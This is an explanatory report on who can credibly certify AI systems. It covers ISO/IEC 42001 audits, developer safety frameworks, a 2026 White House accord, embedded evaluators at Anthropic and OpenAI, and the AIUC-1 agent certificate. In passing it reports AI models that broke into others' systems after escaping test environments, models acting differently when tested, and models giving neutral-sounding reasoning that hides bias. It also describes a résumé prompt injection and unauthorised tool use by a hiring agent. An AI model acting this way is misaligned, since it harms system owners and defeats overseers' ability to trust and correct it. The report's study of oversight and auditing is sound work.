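# Who Has Standing to Certify AI Systems

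## What a certificate for an AI system says and where certifiers get their authority

In AI certification, an outside body examines an AI system, or the company behind it, and confirms in writing that it meets a stated standard. The practice is new in AI but long established in older industries, where laboratories test electrical goods and accountants audit company books. Developers, audit firms, insurers, standards bodies, campaign groups and governments issue statements about AI safety, but they examine different things and get their authority from different sources.

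Suppose a software company sells an AI agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and books interviews for employers. The agent runs on a large language model that the company licenses from a bigger developer. The company's sales page shows four marks: its own AI safety policy, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 (the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work), a private certifier's seal for the agent, and a published scorecard that ranks the model's developer highly.

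| Mark | Who stands behind it | What it covers | What an employer learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety policy | The seller | The company's intentions | What the seller promises to do |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside auditor | The seller's processes | The seller manages AI risks in the way the standard requires |
| Private seal | The certifier that owns the seal | The agent, in one version and one set-up | That version passed the certifier's own tests |
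| Scorecard place | A campaign group | The company that made the underlying model | How that company compares with rivals on the group's criteria |

Nobody has checked whether the agent treats applicants fairly in the form this employer will use, though an employer who sees the four marks could easily conclude that somebody has. The private certifier came nearest, but it tested the agent before the employer added its own job adverts and told the agent to pass only the top tenth of applicants. A 58-year-old applicant can't learn from any of the four marks whether the agent, as this employer runs it this month, scores older people lower.

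More than 60% of the Fortune 500 use Workday's software. In June 2025 the company announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001, and that a second firm, Coalfire, had attested that its practices align with the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute (Workday, 2025). Both firms reviewed the company's AI governance programme. Twenty-seven days before the announcement, a federal court had given preliminary approval to a collective action against Workday by job seekers aged 40 and over (Fisher Phillips, *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*). A year later the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These claims are still allegations. Even if the certificate is accurate, it may do little to settle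 them, because Schellman audited how Workday manages AI and the plaintiffs complain about what the software did to them.

Shea Brown argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that a company can keep excellent governance records and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, and that an audit of its management system will not catch the bias. Brown runs BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, so the argument favors his business. But in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a working group of academics, auditors and company staff also warned that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found few tools that address both how a team builds a system and what the system then does.

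### The chain behind a certificate

The vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines terms for testing and certification in every industry and is maintained by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something meets specified requirements, whether by testing, inspection, audit or certification. The assessment can cover a product, a process, an organisation, a person or even a claim, so a buyer should first check what a certificate covers.

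A company that vouches for its own product makes a *self-declaration*, even if a consultant does the checking under the company's control. A *third-party assessment* is an examination by a body that neither makes nor buys the thing examined. *Certification* is a third party's written statement that something meets a stated standard. A *rating* is a grade or score on a scale, which need not refer to any agreed standard. *Accreditation* is a higher body's formal finding that a certifier is competent and impartial. Workday's press release incorrectly calls its certificate an "accreditation", since Schellman had not examined Workday as a certifier.

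Committees of experts write ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for the hiring agent's certificate. An audit firm examines the seller against the standard and issues the certificate, and an accreditor examines the audit firm. The employer relies on the certificate. The employer's decision affects the applicant, who probably does not know that a certificate exists.

Any link in the chain can fail while the others hold. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, describes a coffee pot whose safety standard covers the cord but not the heating element. An honest, competent laboratory could certify that pot, and nobody would know whether it was safe. Accreditors, at the top of the chain, attest to their own compliance with the standard for accreditors, though staff from similar bodies sometimes assess them as peers. A system meant to replace self-declaration therefore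 depends on it at the top. Nobody in the chain has necessarily promised to pay for a mistake either, since ISO/IEC's dictionary notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself give a legal guarantee.

### Five sources of standing

*Standing* here means a certifier's claim to be believed and relied on. It can rest on a legal mandate, accreditation, expertise combined with access, acceptance by the people who use the result, or money at stake. A certifier may have several of these, but having one does not guarantee the others.

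Law is the easiest source of authority to recognise. The American workplace safety agency, for example, officially recognises private laboratories that test equipment for use at work. But a legislature can give auditors legal authority before anyone knows how to do the audit. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits that cover their recommendation algorithms. Brown, whose firm lobbied over the audit rules, reports that the auditors could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk process and followed its own policies, but that criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved were largely missing, so each firm had to make up its own.

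Accreditation does not require a statute. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, an accreditor's authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance. Accreditation covers only the tasks that the accreditor checked, so an audit firm accredited for management systems may never have tested a hiring model.

Some outside researchers know more about how models fail than most people who have both a mandate and an accreditation, though they have neither themselves. They need access to the systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of the most capable models let assessors see non-public material under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. It recommends creating an accreditation programme for such auditors. The paper is partly advocacy, since its lead author, Miles Brundage, founded a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits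 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

Acceptance can do the work of law. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a US government report, sets two environmental labels side by side. Federal agencies run ENERGY STAR, the label for efficient appliances. A private nonprofit runs LEED, the certificate for green buildings, which more than 185,000 projects have used. Lawmakers came to LEED afterwards, when they wanted something to tie building rules to. The same report passes on a warning that gaining this sort of legitimacy is a major difficulty for any new certificate. (Wide use is also not proof that a label is accurate.)

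An insurer can put up money instead. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group points to Munich Re, which insures against some kinds of AI underperformance, and to Armilla, a start-up that sells warranties, backed by reinsurers, on measures such as a model's accuracy and fairness. One of the group's members worked at Armilla. A firm that pays out when it is wrong has a reason to look carefully, but only at what the policy covers. If the warranty on the hiring agent compensates the employer, the insurer has little direct reason to care about a rejected applicant who never sues.

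The working group also argues that private bodies should not decide what certification is for, because only governments have democratic backing. It cites a count of more than 170 competing frameworks for ethical AI. LEED is a fair counterexample, since nobody elected its founders. But for the hiring agent, the argument seems largely right. An expert can measure a gap of three percentage points between two groups' interview rates, but deciding whether that gap is tolerable takes a value judgment, and a certifier who sets the threshold alone makes that judgment for everyone.

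### Four questions to ask of a scheme

Who authorised the certifier? Who chooses and pays it? What can it see? What does it lose if it is wrong?

For the private seal on the hiring agent, the answers might be these. The certifier authorised itself, wrote the criteria and owns the seal. The seller chose and paid the certifier, which had access to the agent through a test account, without the seller's logs or any detail of the model's training. If the agent turns out to discriminate, the certifier loses some reputation, and its contract limits any refund to the fee. The seal still has some value, but an employer has only the certifier's reputation to rely on.

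Payment is the hardest of the four to get right, because the company under assessment usually chooses and pays its assessor, an arrangement known as *assessed party pays*. Training slides from NIST define a third party as having no interest in the sale between maker and buyer, but note in brackets that it does have a financial interest in the assessment. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, calls it a "pay-for-play business" and looks to accreditors to keep everyone honest. Accreditation helps with incompetence and open favouritism, but the certifier still depends on its client for the next fee. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and a search for other ways to pay.

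Fathom, an American nonprofit, has a stake in this question. It says it has "developed and championed" a model in which government approves private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess AI. It also says bills in California, Ohio and Virginia follow this model. Fathom accepts philanthropic money but refuses corporate donations. The three practitioners it interviews all work at firms that sell assurance services or the tools for them, and none has an obvious reason to play down the need for more assurance.

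Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that differ in what a certifier can see. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company chooses to provide. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top, and Brundage and colleagues judge the two highest levels not yet feasible. They place the best current practice at level one.

A certifier can lose accreditation only if it is accredited, and can lose capital, as an insurer can, only if it has put some up. Fathom's article describes the law as almost entirely unresolved on how far the evaluator, the developer or the company using a system is liable when the system passes an independent evaluation and then harms someone.

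### Why AI is harder to certify than a toaster

Fathom's article uses the safety mark on a toaster as an example of what AI lacks. A tester can learn a good deal about the next thousand toasters by examining one, because a toaster's behavior changes little from day to day. An AI system differs in three ways that affect how long a certificate stays true.

An AI system can give a different answer when the same application is run twice, so a certifier has to decide how many runs are enough. Brown lists this among the questions the profession has not settled. A certifier may need a large number of tests. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of job candidates who differed only in having a typically Black or typically White name, and asked whether to call each one. They used 24,024 pairs per model, with the models' randomness switched off. The oldest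 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, treated the two candidates differently in 5.8% of pairs, and favoured the White name in roughly two-thirds of those. A certifier who tried 100 pairs would expect about six disagreements, split perhaps four to two, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

Developers also change the model after the test. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, called White-named candidates more often by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-named candidates by 0.61 points, and Gao and colleagues found no significant gap in GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026. The study included only one 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about that generation as a whole, but a single reversal is enough to show that a certificate can stop describing a product when the model changes. A seller who switched the hiring agent from the first of these models to the second would have reversed the direction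 of its bias without changing the rest of the product, and the seal on the sales page would look the same. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

An evaluation also depends on how the system will be used. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, tells Fathom that selling the same product to under-18s instead of adults will "completely change the game" for an evaluator. In hiring, much smaller changes matter. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took models that showed almost no bias in a simple résumé test and added realistic details to the prompts: a company name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. The models then favoured Black and female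 candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%, even though every prompt told them not to discriminate. Their written reasoning did not reveal the bias, because it gave neutral-sounding justifications for the decisions. A certifier could therefore test a model honestly, read its explanations carefully, and still miss bias that appears when an employer adds its own details.

Agents such as the one in the hiring example make these problems worse because they take a series of steps, any of which can go wrong. Brown tells Fathom that if a company has no testing set-up, the most an outside auditor can do is attack the system to look for failures, or test small components one at a time and then judge that the whole is "probably safe to use".

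Other industries deal with change through *surveillance*, which means repeating the checks after issuing a certificate. The private bodies that certify radio transmitters for the US communications regulator must take samples from suppliers or the market, retest them and report every year. In AI, according to Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other service. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when any assumption fails. A seal for the hiring agent would then name the model version, the instructions and the settings, and would expire when the seller changed any of them. A seller who updates every few weeks would have to buy new tests each time, which may partly explain why so few clients ask for monitoring.

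## Developers' own safety frameworks and the evaluators they invite in

The seller of the hiring agent wrote its own safety policy, and the developer of the language model it runs on probably wrote one too. Model developers' documents cover more severe harms than a biased shortlist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The framework is a self-declaration, although OpenAI wrote it partly to meet legal requirements in California and Europe.

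### What a framework contains and who can rewrite it

Most frameworks at *frontier* developers, the companies whose models are at or near the limit of what AI can do, are based on thresholds. Each threshold is an ability that would be dangerous without extra protection, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. The company tests each new model for signs of that ability. If it finds the ability or can't rule it out, it is supposed to add safeguards before going further, such as tighter security against theft of the model or filters on its answers. Senior staff judge whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

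A developer with its own safety framework sets the standards, tests its models against them, judges whether they pass, and can change the standards. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023. In the original version, the company committed to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outran its safety measures. Changes needed the approval of Anthropic's own board, after consultation with the trust that helps choose its directors. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

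Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the careless ones set the pace and everyone may end up less safe. The argument has some merit, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to stop matters only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. Anyone who had relied on the older text learned that Anthropic could withdraw it without the consent of a regulator or an auditor. OpenAI had kept a similar option in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California law now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but they don't need anyone's approval to make them.

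Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptable, and it has invited outsiders to check the argument. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the February 2026 report's analysis of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might automate AI research with catastrophic results. METR then issued a second review, covering changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. An invited reviewer can apparently get a company to correct its self-declaration, although Anthropic chose the reviewer in this case.

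### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) The signing followed a series of embarrassments. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other people's systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments.

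The accord has four layers. A company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and should make sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the faults. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

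The accord's signatories did not settle who may serve as an outside assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define a qualified assessor, specify what independence requires or set rules on conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope for assessing them and then issues a favorable report.

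Avani Desai runs Schellman, which certified Workday and sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule that reserved the work for accredited firms would bring it customers. But she is right about the gap, and she doesn't claim that her own profession could fill it alone. She writes that assurance firms know how to examine governance and records, while technical evaluators know how models behave, and that neither background qualifies someone to judge a whole AI system. An AI company could not learn from an accreditor's certificate which firm can catch a model that hides what it is doing.

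The accord's defenders mostly talk about responsibility. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". David Sacks, his AI adviser, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies earn trust through safety, so a firm that wants customers has a commercial reason to be careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", and its text leaves room for later laws.

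Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, offers a better argument for going slowly on rules, though not in defense of the accord. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" assumes more than the science can support. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If so, a government that tried to define a qualified assessor in September 2026 would have been guessing, and might have written the wrong tests into law. But Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that outsiders can develop standards from it, whereas the accord sends the auditor's reports to a committee of the company's own board.

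The accord creates no new legal requirements, so a signatory that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. It is also unclear whether the accord caused what followed, because METR's staff had started work at Anthropic seven weeks before the signing, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already promised on 12 September to bring in evaluators.

### Evaluators with company laptops

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that isn't enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own practices, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. And a model may behave differently when it notices a test. Apollo,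 an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, cites the summer's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had spent the previous couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it was arguing for a role it planned to take on.

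Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The arrangements that followed in autumn went deeper, though unevenly.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian news story, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that the team uses roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team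 as they would to colleagues. Anthropic likens the scheme to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks.

A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Three of the arrangements compare as follows.

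| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size and length | Six people; the first assessment took eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good |
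| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit | None on commenting, if METR keeps the redacted matter secret | No publishing of what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | No publishing of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

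METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, though it sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's arrangement looks more like consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work", and passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. The work may well make the models safer, but it is a bit like Desai's example of the firm that helps build the controls, and it would be a poor basis for a later certificate from Goodfire.

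Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation, which would discourage employees who have something awkward to say. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

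### Money, redaction and the right to leave

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, beyond computing power, devices and desks. The companies they assess don't pay these evaluators fees, but still choose them. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more honestly after factories stopped both choosing and paying them, so it may not be safe to end only one of these practices.

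An evaluator can also depend on a company for access and future invitations. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to be agreeable. Transluce's main protection is that it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how much the refusals mattered. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes similar "meta-transparency" rights to explain the limits of its work. These rights seem useful because a reader who knows that OpenAI withheld the training logs can discount the conclusions accordingly.

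METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November, and they are the best evidence so far of what an invited evaluator can do. Over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, METR conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

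In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, available to METR, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR therefore published an assessment that differed from the company's own, which nobody could have done from the public report alone.

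The public then saw METR's conclusion, but by METR's account, as Bot Mutiny reports it, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In October Anthropic promised to limit redactions to narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. But METR stated that, for its review of the Risk Report, Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information. METR had started this work in August, so an older agreement may explain the difference. The next reports should show whether Anthropic keeps to the narrower terms.

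OpenAI can ask for delays as well as redactions. Under its agreement with Transluce, disputes go to a contact at the company, then to executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee will get Transluce's full findings, including the parts about internal-only models that the public won't see, so it is the most important reader for an evaluator worried about such a model.

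A company can also end the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The essay came out in September, before Anthropic published its terms. The promise in those terms not to veto reports addresses part of the argument, but not the point about revocation. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because the law put them there. Anthropic could choose to ask METR to leave, though this would bring bad publicity, perhaps a lot of it after so much talk of bank examiners.

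Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside. The concern is fair but hard to address quickly, because the people who know how to test frontier models mostly know each other. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold suggests that these ties haven't made it deferential so far.

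### The plan in Frontier AI Auditing

Brundage and colleagues had described a possible, more formal version in January. They define frontier AI auditing as work in which outsiders, with deep access to non-public information, verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. An auditor would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and consider four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Several of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which were in a position to do this sort of work, though the paper notes that authorship doesn't commit their employers.

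The paper sets out four levels of assurance, from AAL-1, where the auditor takes the most on trust, to AAL-4. It recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, though an auditor at that level can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 covers the whole organisation and is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. For AAL-3 and AAL-4, the paper calls for research and pilots first.

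Auditors get more access at higher levels, which can include the models' internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a company might show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or let an AI system summarise it for them.

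On this scale, METR's work at Anthropic seems to have several features of AAL-2. It draws on interviews and internal data, and it examines how fast the company is speeding up, which no test of a single model could settle. Transluce's pilot is probably closer to AAL-1, since it covers selected evaluations of a few models. Neither could rule out deception. An evaluator with a company laptop sees only what the company has put on its network, and two and a half people can't read all of that.

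The paper's safeguards for independence also go further than anything in the accord. Besides standard contract terms and disclosure of financial ties, Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Auditors would define their own criteria instead of confirming the company's. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but not pressure auditors to change their conclusions. Its board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, and the public might get a redacted version. OpenAI's protocols include some of these safeguards, such as conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

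It has not adopted the "auditor of auditors", and no single company could. Brundage and colleagues model this body on the PCAOB, the nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The new body would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could strike off auditors who fell short of them. It would settle Desai's question about who qualifies, and evaluators who were wrong could lose more than their reputation. But it would also face Cotra's problem, because it would have to write standards for tests that nobody has yet shown to work. Starting accreditation early still seems sensible for conflicts of interest, where the accountants' rules apply fairly well, but much less sensible for measuring whether a model is scheming against its developer.

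### When the chemical industry policed itself

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the chemical industry lost much of the public's trust. A few years later the main American trade association for chemical makers launched Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Members had to sign up to it, and it grew to six codes with 106 management practices, including ones on plant safety, waste and transport. Companies reported on their own progress. In the programme's first decade, the association required no outside audit and didn't expel members for falling short.

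The chemical programme is fairly similar to the White House accord. Both followed a run of frightening events and a threat of regulation, and both set out good management practices without penalties. The chemical programme has the advantage that researchers have measured its effects.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known test, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000. They could do it because American law had required factories since 1987 to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, whether or not the owner belonged to any programme. King and Lenox followed about 3,600 facilities, owned by some 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's releases with what was normal for a plant of its size in its line of business. Then they looked at which firms joined and how quickly members and non-members cleaned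 up.

The members were dirtier to begin with than other firms in their line of business, and after joining they improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, since a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the effort to others.

Firms chose whether to join the association, and those that did may have faced problems that the data didn't capture. But a 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, which used statistical methods meant to account for this self-selection, supported the finding. They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that those owned by participating firms emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants whose owners didn't join.

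The same pair also looked at accidents and estimated that participation cut them by about three per hundred plants a year, or close to 70%. "Self-regulation doesn't work" is therefore too simple a reading of Responsible Care. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while air pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, the accord's signatories might do well at stopping models from breaking into other people's servers, because break-ins bring headlines and lawsuits, but badly at preventing harms that are slow or hard to trace to a company.

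In a 2003 paper, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes. They found that Responsible Care, the chemical association's programme, attracted the dirtier firms in its industry, while a forestry programme that did expel members for non-compliance attracted the cleaner ones. In the 2000s the chemical association began to require outside certification of its members' management systems.

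The accord starts with an outside assessor, which Responsible Care didn't have for more than a decade, but it has no way to expel anyone. King and Lenox's study depended on a record of harm that every firm had to report to the public on the same terms, and the accord has no such record. A researcher who wanted to repeat the study on AI developers in 2036 would have to rely mostly on the companies' own disclosures and on evaluators' reports with the best evidence redacted.

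## Private certificates and public scorecards for AI

Only a few of the largest developers have outside evaluators working in their offices. The seller of the hiring agent is more likely to buy an outsider's opinion, and since 2025 it has been able to do so under AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, owns the standard and arranges insurance for the agents it certifies. Its founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to certify agents honestly.

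### How an agent earns an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025. According to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), its founders are Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee; Brandon Wang; and Rajiv Dattani, a former insurance partner at the consultancy McKinsey. They raised $15 million, mainly from Nat Friedman, who used to run the code-hosting site GitHub. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the other investors. Most of these people would like businesses to buy more AI agents. That doesn't make AIUC's tests bad, but its backers probably don't want it to fail most of the agents that apply.

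AIUC develops the standard with a consortium. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes security in cloud computing, names itself as a contributor, along with people from Stanford, MIT, the research nonprofit MITRE, the law firm Orrick, Google Cloud, Cisco and MongoDB. The alliance also keeps a public registry of suppliers' security credentials, and since June 2026 companies in the registry have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The alliance therefore helps to advertise certificates for a standard it helped to write. The consortium also includes more than 250 security chiefs from large companies, according to a press release from KPMG, which itself holds an AIUC-1 certificate. Security chiefs often decide which software their employers may buy. If they ask suppliers for AIUC-1, the standard will have authority by acceptance, without legal backing.

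The 50 or so requirements fall into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Many deal with failures specific to agents. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a job applicant might add white text to a white résumé page, telling the hiring agent to rank them first. An agent might also use its tools in ways nobody authorised, such as cancelling interviews when it has permission only to book them. A tester can try thousands of such attacks and count how many succeed.

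Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) sets out the procedure, which usually takes four to eight weeks. First the seller chooses which agent to submit. AIUC's staff then compare the seller's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and work with the seller to fix whatever is missing. Next, AIUC attacks the agent to see whether it leaks data, makes things up, obeys injected instructions, uses its tools unsafely or produces harmful output. Finally, an audit firm reviews the evidence and determines whether the agent and the company meet the standard.

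Schellman only audits, so it avoids the conflict of interest that its chief executive, Desai, warned of in the White House accord. But AIUC helps the seller repair the gaps and then runs test attacks to see whether the repairs worked. Schellman can check AIUC's paperwork, but it doesn't rerun the attacks.

The company selling an AI agent chooses its own auditor, as Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC decides which audit firms are eligible. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on 4 November. AIUC also wrote the standard and profits when more companies adopt it, and no higher body has checked AIUC's competence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the British firm's audits for the scheme and mentions its three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001.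 Those accreditations are relevant to the paperwork but not to attacks on agents.

Sensiba writes that an accredited auditor must review the code, configuration and logs of the agent in use, which is much more than a certifier with a test account could examine. AIUC also repeats its technical tests every quarter, between annual audits. It helps that the scheme includes this monitoring, because few clients ask for it, but a seller can still change its agent several times between tests.

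Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also finds that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The seller decides what counts as one and which tools, data and settings the audit covers. Some requirements in the safety and society areas call for judgment, and a seller can satisfy them with documents alone. An employer who bought the hiring agent would need to know whether anyone had sent it enough matched pairs of applications to detect a bias against older people, but Schellman's list of tests doesn't include that information.

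### Insurance as a check on the tester

Kvist told Fortune (2025) that "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." He is right about the cars. Insurance companies fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs their best-known crash tests in the United States and usually buys the cars from dealers, so a car maker can't hire a gentler tester. AIUC's customers, by contrast, apply to be tested, pay for it and get help to pass.

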